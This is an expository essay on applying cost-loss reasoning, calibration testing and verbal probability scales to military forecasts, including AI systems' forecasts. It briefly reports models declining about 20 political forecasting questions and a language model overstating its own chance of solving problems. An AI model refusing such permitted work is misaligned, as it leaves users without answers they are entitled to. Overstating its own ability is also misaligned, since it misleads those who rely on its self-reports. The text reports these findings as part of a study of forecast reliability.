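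| Cost of cancelling late | Average cost of waiting | Best choice now |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | Wait |
| 42.5 | 20 | Wait or cancel |
| Impossible to cancel late | 25 | Cancel |

Regnier and Harr, in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, apply the same reasoning to hurricanes. They replace the usual choice, "protect or don't protect", with "protect or wait", which the decision maker faces again every six hours when a new forecast comes out. Their rule is to protect only if *C* is less than *pL* minus the value of waiting. In the landing, *pL* is 25 and the value of waiting, compared with committing now, is 10, which leaves 15. *C*, for cancelling, is 20, so it is too early to cancel.

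These figures assume that a landing ordered after the second forecast is as good as one ordered now. If the enemy would use those hours to bring up reserves, the commander has to add the resulting loss to the 15. If the added loss exceeds 5, cancelling now is better.

### How far the next forecast may move

In a second version of the landing, the costs and the current 0.25 probability of bad weather are the same, but the next forecast will put the probability at either 0.20 or 0.30, with equal chances. At 0.20, the commander goes ahead at an average cost of 20. At 0.30, going ahead costs 30 on average, the same as cancelling late. Waiting therefore costs 25 on average, and the best choice is to cancel now. The right order has changed because the next forecast can no longer move the probability far enough to be useful.

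An adviser who reports only "25%" has therefore left out something the commander needs. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, show that the choice between acting and waiting depends on two further probabilities. They write *p′* for the chance that the next forecast will be bad enough to make the user cancel, and *p̂* for the chance of bad weather if it isn't. Cancelling now is best when

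*C*(now) < *p′* × *C*(late) + (1 − *p′*) × *p̂* × *L*

In the original landing *p′* is 0.4 and *p̂* is 0.05, so the right-hand side is the 15 worked out above.

Ordinary forecasts include neither number, but a forecaster with good records can estimate both. Jewson and colleagues do this for temperature, assuming that the forecasts are calibrated and the errors follow a bell curve. If a forecast is well calibrated, its latest change should not help predict its remaining error, because the forecaster would already have used that information. The variance of the change therefore equals the variance of the early forecast's error minus that of the later one's. For summer temperatures in Stockholm, the typical errors were 4.21 degrees for the early forecast and 3.79 for the later one, so the forecast typically moved by about 1.8 degrees between the two. A computer then simulates many possible versions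 of the next forecast, counts how many would lead to cancellation, and averages the risk in the rest.

They tested this method against three simpler strategies: always deciding on the early forecast, always waiting for the later one, and applying the *C*/*L* rule to each forecast as it arrives. In 10,000 simulated cases, none of the three did better on average at any cost setting, though some did equally well. They had built the cases to fit their assumptions, so this result mostly confirms that the mathematics works.

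The harder test used 2,760 real summer days in Stockholm between 1989 and 2018, with forecasts made 108 and 36 hours ahead. "Bad weather" meant a temperature in the top 30%. The new method gave the best results at most settings, but applying *C*/*L* to each forecast sometimes beat it when a late cancellation cost half the loss or more. Jewson and colleagues attribute most of the differences from the simulation to chance, since the sample was smaller, but say that real forecast errors may not have fitted their assumptions. They chose forecasts three days apart to make the benefit easier to see, so the gain from waiting six hours could be much smaller.

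The arithmetic applies to any forecast, but its inputs require a record of how much earlier forecasts changed. A military system that predicts when a convoy will arrive could build that record fairly quickly. A system that predicts whether an enemy general will attack probably could not, so the staff would have to guess how much its estimate might change, then check whether a different guess would change the commander's order.

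*Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2025) suggests saying how often a later forecast turns out to be more accurate than the current one, for example nine times out of ten. That is easy to understand, but a commander also needs to know whether the later forecast might cross the threshold, and it can nearly always be more accurate without ever doing so. *Information forecasting for hurricane preparation* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) proposes an "information forecast", which estimates how much better informed the decision maker will be after the next update. For the landing, it could read: "The last chance to recall the ships is at 0500. The next forecast is due at 0400, and there is a 60% chance that it will lower the risk to about 5% and a 40% chance that it will raise the risk to about 55%."

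Such a statement also allows a quick check on the system. The possible readings, weighted by their chances, must average to the current figure, as they do here: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.25. If they averaged 0.40, the current figure should already be 0.40.

### Keeping the decision open

The value of waiting depends on preparations made well beforehand. In the landing, the commander loses 20 if the fleet cannot turn back, and 15 on average if it can turn back at a loss of 30. Preparations that make a late recall possible, such as carrying spare fuel or setting up a reliable signal, are therefore worth making if they add no more than 5 to the loss.

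Regnier and Feldmeier (2022), in *D Minus Months*, study the decisions made in the months before D-Day, whereas most accounts concentrate on the last few briefings. Those earlier decisions set up the forecasting process and committed resources on a national scale. Regnier and Feldmeier argue that this work prepared the Allies both to invade and to keep the decision open until the last possible hour, when the useful forecasts became available. Eisenhower could postpone the invasion on 4 June only because most of the fleet could still stop or turn round.

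Shortening the preparations has a similar effect, because the commander can then decide later and with a better forecast. In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) measured this effect using US hurricane forecasts from 2014 to 2018. In some regions, for decisions due 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six hours cut from the required notice could reduce the rate of false alarms by more than 10%. Loading ships faster may therefore improve the advice a headquarters receives as much as buying a better model would.

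Early forecasts still matter for decisions that set up later ones. *Extended range verification using economic value* (Regnier and Feldmeier, 2021) modelled a user who acts once on a long-range forecast and again on a short-range one, like someone who reserves a tent for a garden party and later decides whether to rent it. The study used spring temperature forecasts for 20 American weather stations. The long-range forecast had no value if the user could put off every cost until the short-range forecast arrived. Its value also depended heavily on whether the user needed both actions to avoid the loss or could get much of the protection from either one. The paper's military examples are moving ships and stores into position early and reserving assets. An AI system's five-day estimate may therefore justify moving fuel forward without being strong enough to justify ordering the attack.

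### Losses that nobody can price

One objection is that a commander cannot put a number on the loss of a battalion or an alliance. Losses are hard to estimate even in civilian disaster planning, and *Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) calls this a well-known limitation of cost-loss analysis.

Some researchers assign dollar values to the consequences they can price. Gulati, Sampson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing economic value of skilled tropical cyclone forecasts at sites*, extended a cost-loss model of US military bases to include injuries and evacuations. According to FIU News' *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026), they put the average cost of an injury at $133,066 and estimated that skilled forecasts save between about $200,000 per storm at smaller bases and more than $70 million at larger ones. Such figures help to justify a forecasting budget,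 but they would not help much with a decision whose main harm might be a wider war.

The commander seldom needs to say exactly how bad each outcome would be. At a 25% chance of bad weather, the choice between cancelling and committing depends only on whether a failed landing would be more than four times as bad as a cancelled one, which a commander can often judge without putting a number on either.

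Ranges help even more when waiting is an option. If the two cancellation losses stay at 20 and 30 and *L* varies, the expected loss is 12 + 0.03*L* for waiting, 0.25*L* for committing and 20 for cancelling now. Waiting is best for any *L* between about 55 and 267, or when a failed landing is roughly 3 to 13 times as bad as an early cancellation. Two generals who put it at 5 times and 10 times don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should wait. Someone who puts it at 20 times should cancel now, so their disagreement with the generals is worth the commander's time.

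A second version of the objection is that an insurer can rely on averages, but a commander lands only once and will never get the average result of 15. The usual answer is to measure outcomes by how much they matter to the decision maker. Wilks gives the example of someone who prefers a certain $1,000 to a coin toss for $2,000 because the second thousand is worth less to them than the first. Similarly, a commander who considers losing a whole army more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it can use a larger *L*, which lowers the threshold for cancelling. The calculation still works for a single decision, though it does not guarantee a good outcome.

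Ranges fail when the stakes are extreme. If a strike might start a nuclear war, one adviser might consider the war 100 times as bad as holding back, and another 100,000 times. Their thresholds would be 1% and 0.001%, and no system has enough of a track record in judging enemy intentions to tell those probabilities apart. Output that looks more precise would only hide this. The staff would do better to tell the commander that the calculation cannot settle the decision and to look for an option that is easier to reverse.

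### Who sets the threshold

Estimating the probability and setting the threshold require different knowledge. The probability is a claim about the world that later events can help to check. The threshold reflects how much loss the commander will accept for the sake of the mission, a judgment the commander must answer for. Wilks considers probability forecasts essential because they keep the forecaster's role separate from the decision maker's. By his account, the meteorologist Gringorten derived a version of the cost-loss model in 1950 partly to show why the two roles should be separate.

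A forecaster who adjusts a probability to allow for the harm of failure can lead the commander to the wrong decision. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of bad weather is 0.15 but reports 0.25 to be on the safe side. The commander's threshold of 0.2 already allows for how bad a failed landing would be, so that harm is counted twice and the commander cancels a landing that should have gone ahead. The commander cannot detect this from the number. The habit also spoils the forecaster's record, since nobody can later tell a bad estimate from a cautious one. The same forecast may also serve a bomber force and a landing fleet with quite different limits, and a shaded number can suit only one of them.

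US military bases divide the work in roughly this way when a hurricane approaches. Weather staff recommend a level of readiness, and the base commander sets it after considering other factors, such as whether vulnerable assets are present (Sampson, Schumacher and colleagues, 2012, *An Objective Aid for DoD Base Preparations in Advance of Tropical Cyclones*). The split is not complete, because the software aid described in the paper needs thresholds to turn wind probabilities into recommended levels. The threshold for destructive winds within 24 hours is 8%. Acting at 8% amounts to assuming that, if the winds arrive, preparation will prevent damage worth at least 12.5 times its cost. That may be reasonable for a base full of aircraft but too cautious once the aircraft have been flown out.

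Any AI system that displays "go" or "no go", or sounds an alarm at a fixed level, has a threshold of this kind. Its designers may have chosen the threshold deliberately or left it at 50%, which is right only if cancelling does half as much harm as the loss would. The display should show the threshold next to the probability and let the commander change it.

If the threshold is left to the commander, one who badly wants to attack can look at a 25% risk and decide on the spot that 30% is acceptable. The best protection is to agree on the threshold before the forecast arrives and record the reasons. The staff can find it by asking about cases ("Would you still sail at 10%? At 30%?") rather than for *C* and *L*. Agreeing in advance also helps when there is no time for discussion, because the system can alert the commander as soon as the probability crosses the threshold. The commander can still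 change the threshold if the stakes change, for instance because a second division now depends on the landing, but a new forecast is not a reason to change it.

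## Testing whether the system's probabilities can be believed

The threshold rule leads to the right decision only if the probability is accurate. In the invented landing, cancelling loses 20 and landing in bad weather loses 100. If the system gives a 10% chance of bad weather, landing has an expected loss of 10, so the commander should land. But if bad weather follows 40% of the system's "10%" forecasts, the expected loss from landing is 40, twice the loss from cancelling, and the screen still shows 10%. Before a commander relies on a new forecast, someone therefore has to compare the system's past probabilities with what happened.

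### Reading a calibration table

The basic check is to group past forecasts by stated probability and count how often the predicted event happened in each group. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) applied this check to a language model's estimates of its own chance of solving each of 87 open problems in a branch of geometry.

| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
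|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

In a calibrated system, the last two columns would match. Here the model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved 10% of the problems. The estimates were still somewhat useful, because the model solved 24% of the problems where it had estimated a 70% to 89% chance of success, but only 5% of those where its estimate was lower.

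Testers can correct a fault like this by relabelling, so that the screen shows 5% whenever the model produces 55%. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, write that this correction is always possible in principle but cannot improve a system's ability to separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Relabelling also needs enough cases, and three successes in eight attempts is a poor basis for changing "83%" to "38%".

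Miscalibration can come from a single bad assumption. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) compared two ways of turning hourly rain forecasts into a six-hour forecast. When a neural network forecast a 90% chance of at least a little rain 12 hours ahead, it rained about 90% of the time. A simpler method treated each hour as independent, and its 90% forecasts came true only 77% of the time, because wet hours tend to come together. A military system that combines the hourly risks of a patrol being spotted could make the same mistake.

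### Calibrated but useless

Suppose bad weather occurs on 30 of 100 possible landing days. A system that forecasts a 30% chance of bad weather every day is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the commander choose a day. Since 30% is above the landing's threshold of 20%, the commander would cancel every time.

A better system gives 10% on 60 of the days and 60% on the other 40. The weather turns out bad on 6 of the 60 days and 24 of the 40, so this system is calibrated too, and the commander can use it to choose between days. *Forecast Verification*, a guide from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, uses **sharpness** to mean the tendency to give extreme probabilities. A system that always gives the long-run average, or base rate, has no sharpness. But sharpness doesn't measure whether forecasts are right. A system that gave 0% on the same 60 days and 100% on the same 40 would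 be as sharp as possible, but wrong on 22 of the 100 days.

The **Brier score** combines these qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is each stated probability, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The system that always gives 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

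| What the system gives | Brier score | Average loss per day at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0.21 | 20 |
| 10% on 60 days, 60% on 40 days | 0.15 | 14 |
| 0% on 60 days, 100% on 40 days | 0.22 | 14 |

The all-or-nothing system has the worst score, but in this landing it leads to the same orders as the best-scoring system, because 0% and 10% are both below the threshold and 60% and 100% are both above it. It would mislead a commander with a threshold of 5%, who would sail on the "0%" days and face a 10% risk. Testers therefore need to know the threshold as well as the score.

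Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows what is wrong with each system. The score equals the penalty for miscalibration, minus the credit for separating good days from bad ones, plus a term for how variable the weather is. For the all-or-nothing system, that is 0.07 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.22. Relabelling its forecasts as 10% and 60% removes the 0.07 penalty and makes it the best system. Relabelling cannot help the system that always gives 30%, because it has no penalty to remove and earns no credit.

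A Brier score also means little unless it is compared with the score from always giving the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four older Claude models, without internet search, on about 1,500 betting-market questions that were settled after most of the models' training. The models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. That is well below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, but giving the base rate for every question would have scored 0.216, so the models' knowledge of each question added rather little.

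### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a system has made 18 recommendations and all 18 were right. If its true success rate were *s*, the chance of such a run would be *s*¹⁸, which falls below 5% only when *s* is below about 0.85. So at the usual 95% confidence, this record rules out only success rates below about 85%, and the system could still fail about one time in seven.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much risk the commander can accept:

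| Highest acceptable failure rate | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

The last row is the lower threshold from the nuclear example, and no record of real crises will ever be that long.

Checking calibration takes even more cases, because each row of the table needs its own set. If the system forecasts 10% and the true rate is 40%, twenty forecasts are usually enough to reveal the error, since about eight of the events would happen instead of two. Distinguishing a true rate of 18% from one of 22% takes about 600 forecasts, and the landing's threshold lies between those two rates.

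These figures also assume that the cases are independent and resemble the decision ahead, unlike the fine-weather forecasts of May 1944.

### How well national security officials do

An AI system's record should be compared with that of the people who would otherwise make the estimate. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials at four military colleges run by Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. About three-quarters were serving officers, whom armies normally send to such colleges around the time they become colonels. The judgments were collected in 19 sessions between 2015 and 2023, and each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and the others were forecasts.

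The officials were very overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and when they claimed complete certainty they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, which shows they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit.

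They also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. For 280 pairs of questions, Friedman asked some officials for the chance that, say, Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance of the reverse. The average answers to a pair should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%. A staff that asks only "How likely is an attack?" may therefore get a higher figure than one that also asks how likely it is that no attack will come.

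Before they began, some officials, chosen at random, spent about two minutes reading a warning about earlier participants' overconfidence. Their average Brier score was better than the other officials' (0.274 against 0.291), almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. They still did worse than someone who always said 50%. Each official took only one survey, so the study cannot show whether the effect lasts.

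These were quick answers with nothing at stake, and finished staff work may be better. Friedman cites an earlier study that found a Canadian intelligence unit's 1,514 forecasts to be *under*confident. But a commander with minutes to decide is likely to rely on quick judgments like those Friedman measured.

### How well language models do

AI systems built on language models now forecast world events about as accurately as very good human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer AI forecasts. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that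 sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this "frozen human baseline".

A live contest avoids that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

Models with similar accuracy can still differ in calibration. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight recent models 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before that date. They sorted each model's forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and averaged the gaps between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. With search, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate,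 but the average gap was 5.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the landing, an 11-point error could make the system display 15% when the true probability was 26%, and so reverse the order.

The test showed no clear sign of miscalibration in GPT-6 Astra, although it was too small to rule out errors of several points. With 287 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose answers were spread evenly over the ten groups would show an average gap of about 6 points through luck alone.

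The same study gives reasons for caution about trusting such forecasts in war. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. Only 15 questions concerned geopolitics, and searching for evidence slightly lowered the average score on them. In some runs, the two GPT-6 models declined to answer about 20 questions, mostly political ones, which a headquarters might most want answered.

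Good calibration on one kind of question also does not guarantee good calibration on another. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in language models' football forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that leading models gave probabilities higher than the observed frequencies on betting-market questions. The model that tried the geometry problems was far more overconfident than the models in either paper.

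*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) provides the evidence closest to the questions a commander would ask. It tested models on 42 questions about the first days of the war with Iran, giving them only the news available at each point. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about political signals and leaders' intentions. The paper does not treat the exercise as a forecasting benchmark, partly because the answer to many questions was "not yet" rather than "no".

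### Why a good record may not hold in war

A system's past accuracy is evidence of how it will perform only under similar conditions. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets did well on its original images. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, when testers changed the sensor and the viewing angle, the program was right only about 25% of the time, while its confidence score was 90%. The general who described the test called the program "confidently wrong", according to Air Force Times. The program is old, but any system used with a new sensor, in a new season or against a new enemy carries the same risk.

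Even a change in how far ahead the system looks can make its record irrelevant. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* gives an example in which a score for distinguishing unusually cold periods in Europe from other periods fell from 0.859 in the first week to 0.593 in the fifth, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Success at predicting where a convoy will be in an hour is little evidence that the system can predict where it will be tomorrow.

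Many of the events that matter most are rare. An army may face only one or two contested river crossings in a war. Testers can add other enemy attacks to the record, but then someone has to judge whether those attacks were similar enough to a river crossing.

An enemy may also change the evidence on purpose, for instance by sending empty fuel trucks past a system that watches for them. Wang and colleagues describe a case that shows how this could work, although nobody intended to deceive. Eight models estimated the chance that India would launch an uncrewed test flight by mid-September. With web search alone, four of them put it between 50% and 75%. At least two of those four relied on a launch window relayed on social media, despite a newer statement from the head of the programme pointing to the end of the year or later. The launch did not happen. An enemy could plant equally specific rumours.

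Finally, acting on a forecast can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. If the brigade commander blows the bridge because the system gives a 70% chance that the column will try to cross, nobody may ever find out whether it would have tried. If the commander blows the bridge whenever the forecast is above 50% and leaves it standing otherwise, the record will contain outcomes only for the low forecasts. The system could then look well calibrated while its high forecasts, which lead to irreversible action, remain untested.

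### What can still be tested

Large questions often depend on smaller ones that recur. For example, whether the column will cross before dawn depends partly on how fast it can move and whether the sensors have identified its vehicles correctly. A headquarters can check hundreds of predictions about these smaller questions. It should log each prediction before the outcome is known, including those nobody acted on, and keep separate tables of results for night, bad weather and each sensor. Testing the system on past events is quicker, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests.

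Exercises can supply some of the missing outcomes. After a mock battle, the officer playing the enemy can say what the plan was and whether a given move was a feint, so testers can score the system's forecasts of intent. The scores apply only partly to real war, since that officer usually comes from the same army and risks nothing.

Other checks don't require knowing the outcomes. Testers can ask for the chance that the enemy will attack and, separately, the chance that it will not, and check that the answers add up to 100%. They can also ask the same question twice. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports that when a forecaster built on a small language model was asked again with the same evidence, its probability moved by 6 percentage points on average. The researchers needed that figure for a test of deception in which they added news articles to the evidence. They also added balanced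 articles as a placebo and counted only the movement beyond what the placebo caused. A headquarters could test its own system in the same way with planted reports.

The test should cover whatever the commander will receive. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), which deals with advice to small farmers, recommends scoring the warning itself if users get only a yes-or-no warning. If the commander receives a recommended plan, experts may have to check whether it could work. In a US Air Force experiment reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some were wrong.

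### When the system should give no number

A system should withhold a probability if nobody has defined the event and its deadline, if the inputs fall outside the conditions it was tested in, or if its record is too short to rule out an error that would reverse the commander's decision. In the bridge example, the display could read: "90% chance that the column can reach the bridge by 0300, based on 400 logged road movements. No tested basis for estimating whether it will try to cross."

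When the system has no basis for an estimate, it should not show 50%, because a commander whose threshold for acting is 20% would read that as a reason to act.

The objection to withholding an untested probability is that the commander will fall back on human judgment, which may be worse. Friedman's results make this a serious concern. A reasonable compromise is for the system to give staff the estimate if they ask, label it as untested, and keep it from triggering any alarm. Staff can then check whether the commander would give the same order at 30% as at 80%.

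## Stating likelihood in words or numbers

In March 1951 the CIA warned American policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent told the story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*.

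In 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that the officers privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The assessment's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

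Most forecasting software computes likelihood as a number, so displaying it as a word loses information. Intelligence services still prefer words, for reasons of varying merit.

### The official scales

Kent's remedy was a fixed list of terms in which "probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Many intelligence services now have such lists. The American list is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for all US intelligence analysis. NATO doctrine has a shorter list, and Britain's list leaves gaps between its ranges.

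| US Directive 203 | NATO doctrine | UK scale |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | – | Remote chance: up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: under 10% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 10–40% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Even chance: 40–60% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely: 60–90% | Likely, probable: 55–75% |
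| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: over 90% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | – | Almost certain: 95% or more |

An 85% chance is therefore "very likely" to an American analyst, "likely" to a NATO one and "highly likely" to a British one.

The ranges are also set without regard to the decision. In the invented landing, the commander should cancel if the chance of bad weather is above 20%. The American scale happens to have a boundary at 20%, so the commander can go ahead on "very unlikely" and cancel on "unlikely". NATO's "unlikely" runs from 10% to 40%, so a commander who hears only that word cannot tell whether to cancel.

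### What readers make of the words

Publishing a scale does not make people follow it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight statements from US intelligence reports, including one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each statement, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer meant. One group saw only the words. The others could click a link to the Directive 203 table, hover over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets beside the word.

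The researchers then measured how much each participant's range overlapped the official one. For example, the directive defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%. If a participant took it to mean 1–15%, the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
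| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Word with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Word with hover text | 40% | 65% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link or the hover text ever used it. Most readers will not see a definition that they have to click or hover to open, and a commander in a hurry may open it less often than a survey volunteer.

Another experiment, with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States, tested whether the word is needed alongside the range. Participants first saw the NATO scale and then read a forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Some read that this was "likely" or "unlikely", some read the word with its NATO range, and some read only the range. Among people who got only the word, the median estimate was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", although they had just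 seen the scale. Those who got a range gave clearly different estimates for the two forecasts, and adding the word to the range made no measurable difference.

The near-total confusion of "likely" with "unlikely" is probably exaggerated. The forecast concerned half the civilians, and "half" was the only quantity in the word-only version, so it may have drawn some answers towards 50%. When Wintle and colleagues asked what the words meant outside any report, the average answers were 22% for "unlikely" and 75% for "likely". Both experiments still support putting figures in the sentence itself. In both, people who were better with numbers matched the words to the official ranges better, which undermines the idea that words help readers who struggle with figures.

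Professionals misread the scales too. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. On the British scale, a "remote chance" is at most 5%, but the participants' estimates ran from 5% to 65%. Their median was 30%, compared with 10% for "highly unlikely". They took "realistic possibility" to mean 60%, although the British range stops at 50%. The participants were reading English as a foreign language, as many officers in a NATO headquarters do. If a forecasting system reported a "remote chance" of a storm, some of those officers could cancel a landing that should go ahead.

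The same study tested whether pictures do better. Participants saw a chart of lines linking twelve people to an insurgent group and estimated the chance that each person belonged to it. The chart showed each probability in words or by the darkness or thickness of the line. Estimates followed the intended probabilities about equally well for words and darkness, and less well for thickness. When a link appeared a second time, participants repeated their first estimate 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. Participants were not told whether darker lines meant a higher or lower probability, and about a fifth assumed lower. The study did not include printed percentages, so it gives no reason to replace them with shading.

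A verbal scale can at least start from how people already use the words. Researchers can ask people how well various percentages fit each term, then put the boundary where two neighbouring terms fit equally well. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that readers understood scales built this way better than the official American, British and climate-science ones. Such scales reduce misreading, but each word still covers a wide range of probabilities, and a decision threshold may fall inside that range.

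### What words do better

Phrases that express likelihood often also suggest what to do. "There is some chance of an attack" and "an attack is doubtful" can describe the same probability, but the first suggests preparing and the second suggests not bothering. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its effect was described as "quite uncertain", although other people had assigned the two phrases the same probability.

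Two experiments with about 860 people in total compared words and numbers in forecasts from an imaginary financial adviser. The adviser said a stock was "likely" or "unlikely" to rise substantially, or gave a figure of 70–75% or 20–25%. In the second experiment, participants rated the forecast's clarity before learning the outcome. For the low forecasts, they rated the figure as conveying the probability more clearly, but "unlikely" as conveying the recommendation more clearly.

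After a low forecast, participants found the adviser who had given a number more credible if the stock rose, and the one who had said "unlikely" more credible if it did not. For high forecasts, the format made no difference. An intelligence service therefore cannot count on either numbers or words to protect its reputation. However, each participant judged only one invented forecast, and a commander who sees hundreds may come to judge an adviser by their track record.

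Calling an outcome "unlikely" can imply a recommendation, but not a reliable one. The word means only that the probability is below 50%, and the right order depends on the commander's threshold. If the chance of bad weather is 25% and the commander's threshold for cancelling is lower, "bad weather is unlikely" encourages the commander to sail when the better choice is to cancel. If the system has a recommendation, it should state it separately from the probability.

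Even a low estimate, such as "a 20% chance of attack", draws attention to the attack, so it would be better to also display the 80% chance of no attack.

### Whether numbers give false precision

The most common objection to numbers is that they make a guess look like a measurement. US intelligence agencies left them out of a 2007 estimate on Iraq because numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". In a 2015 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, said it did not condone percentages for likelihood and offered analysts dozens of approved words and phrases instead.

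If the objection is right, officials who see "65%" should be quicker to act than officials who see "likely", and less interested in further information. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials, most of them lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents. The officials read about proposed operations with the probabilities in either words or numbers, and rated on a seven-point scale their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

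The clearest result came from 199 officials who considered a raid to free hostages in Syria. When likelihood was stated in numbers instead of words, average support for the raid was lower (4.52 versus 5.33) and support for waiting was higher (4.11 versus 3.14). The other 208 officials considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to a foreign army. Numbers made no reliable difference to their overall support for acting, but these officials were also more willing to wait when given numbers.

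The two versions of the raid differed in risk, however. In one, it was "likely" that the hostages were at the site and "very likely" that troops could bring them out alive if so. In the other, these chances were 65% and 80%, which makes a 52% chance of success. An older review of how people read such words, which the paper cites, puts "likely" at 69% and "very likely" at 85%, or 59% together. The difference was larger for the risk of harming civilians, which was "unlikely" in one version, or 16% according to the same review, and 35% in the other. The officials who saw numbers may have been more cautious simply because their plan was riskier. The experiment is still good evidence against a *strong* tendency for numbers to embolden people, but it does not show that numbers make them wiser, also because waiting is not always right when the hostages could be moved.

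Officials did worse with numbers, on average, when they had to produce the estimates themselves. In a second experiment by the same researchers, the 208 officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven standard terms. The average error score was 14% worse for those who used percentages, mainly because they chose more extreme values. The gap shrank to 6–8% when the researchers allowed for how people use the terms in practice, and among the better half of the estimators it was too small to distinguish from chance.

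A headquarters should take care when staff officers enter their own percentages, because those estimates can be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that even a two-minute warning about overconfidence made such estimates somewhat less extreme. Overconfidence is much less of a concern with software whose probabilities have passed a calibration test.

Stating likelihood in words also reduces accuracy. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* analyzed 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that they became less accurate when rounded to the coarse ranges that standard terms cover. The detail lost in rounding was therefore real information, even on questions about world politics.

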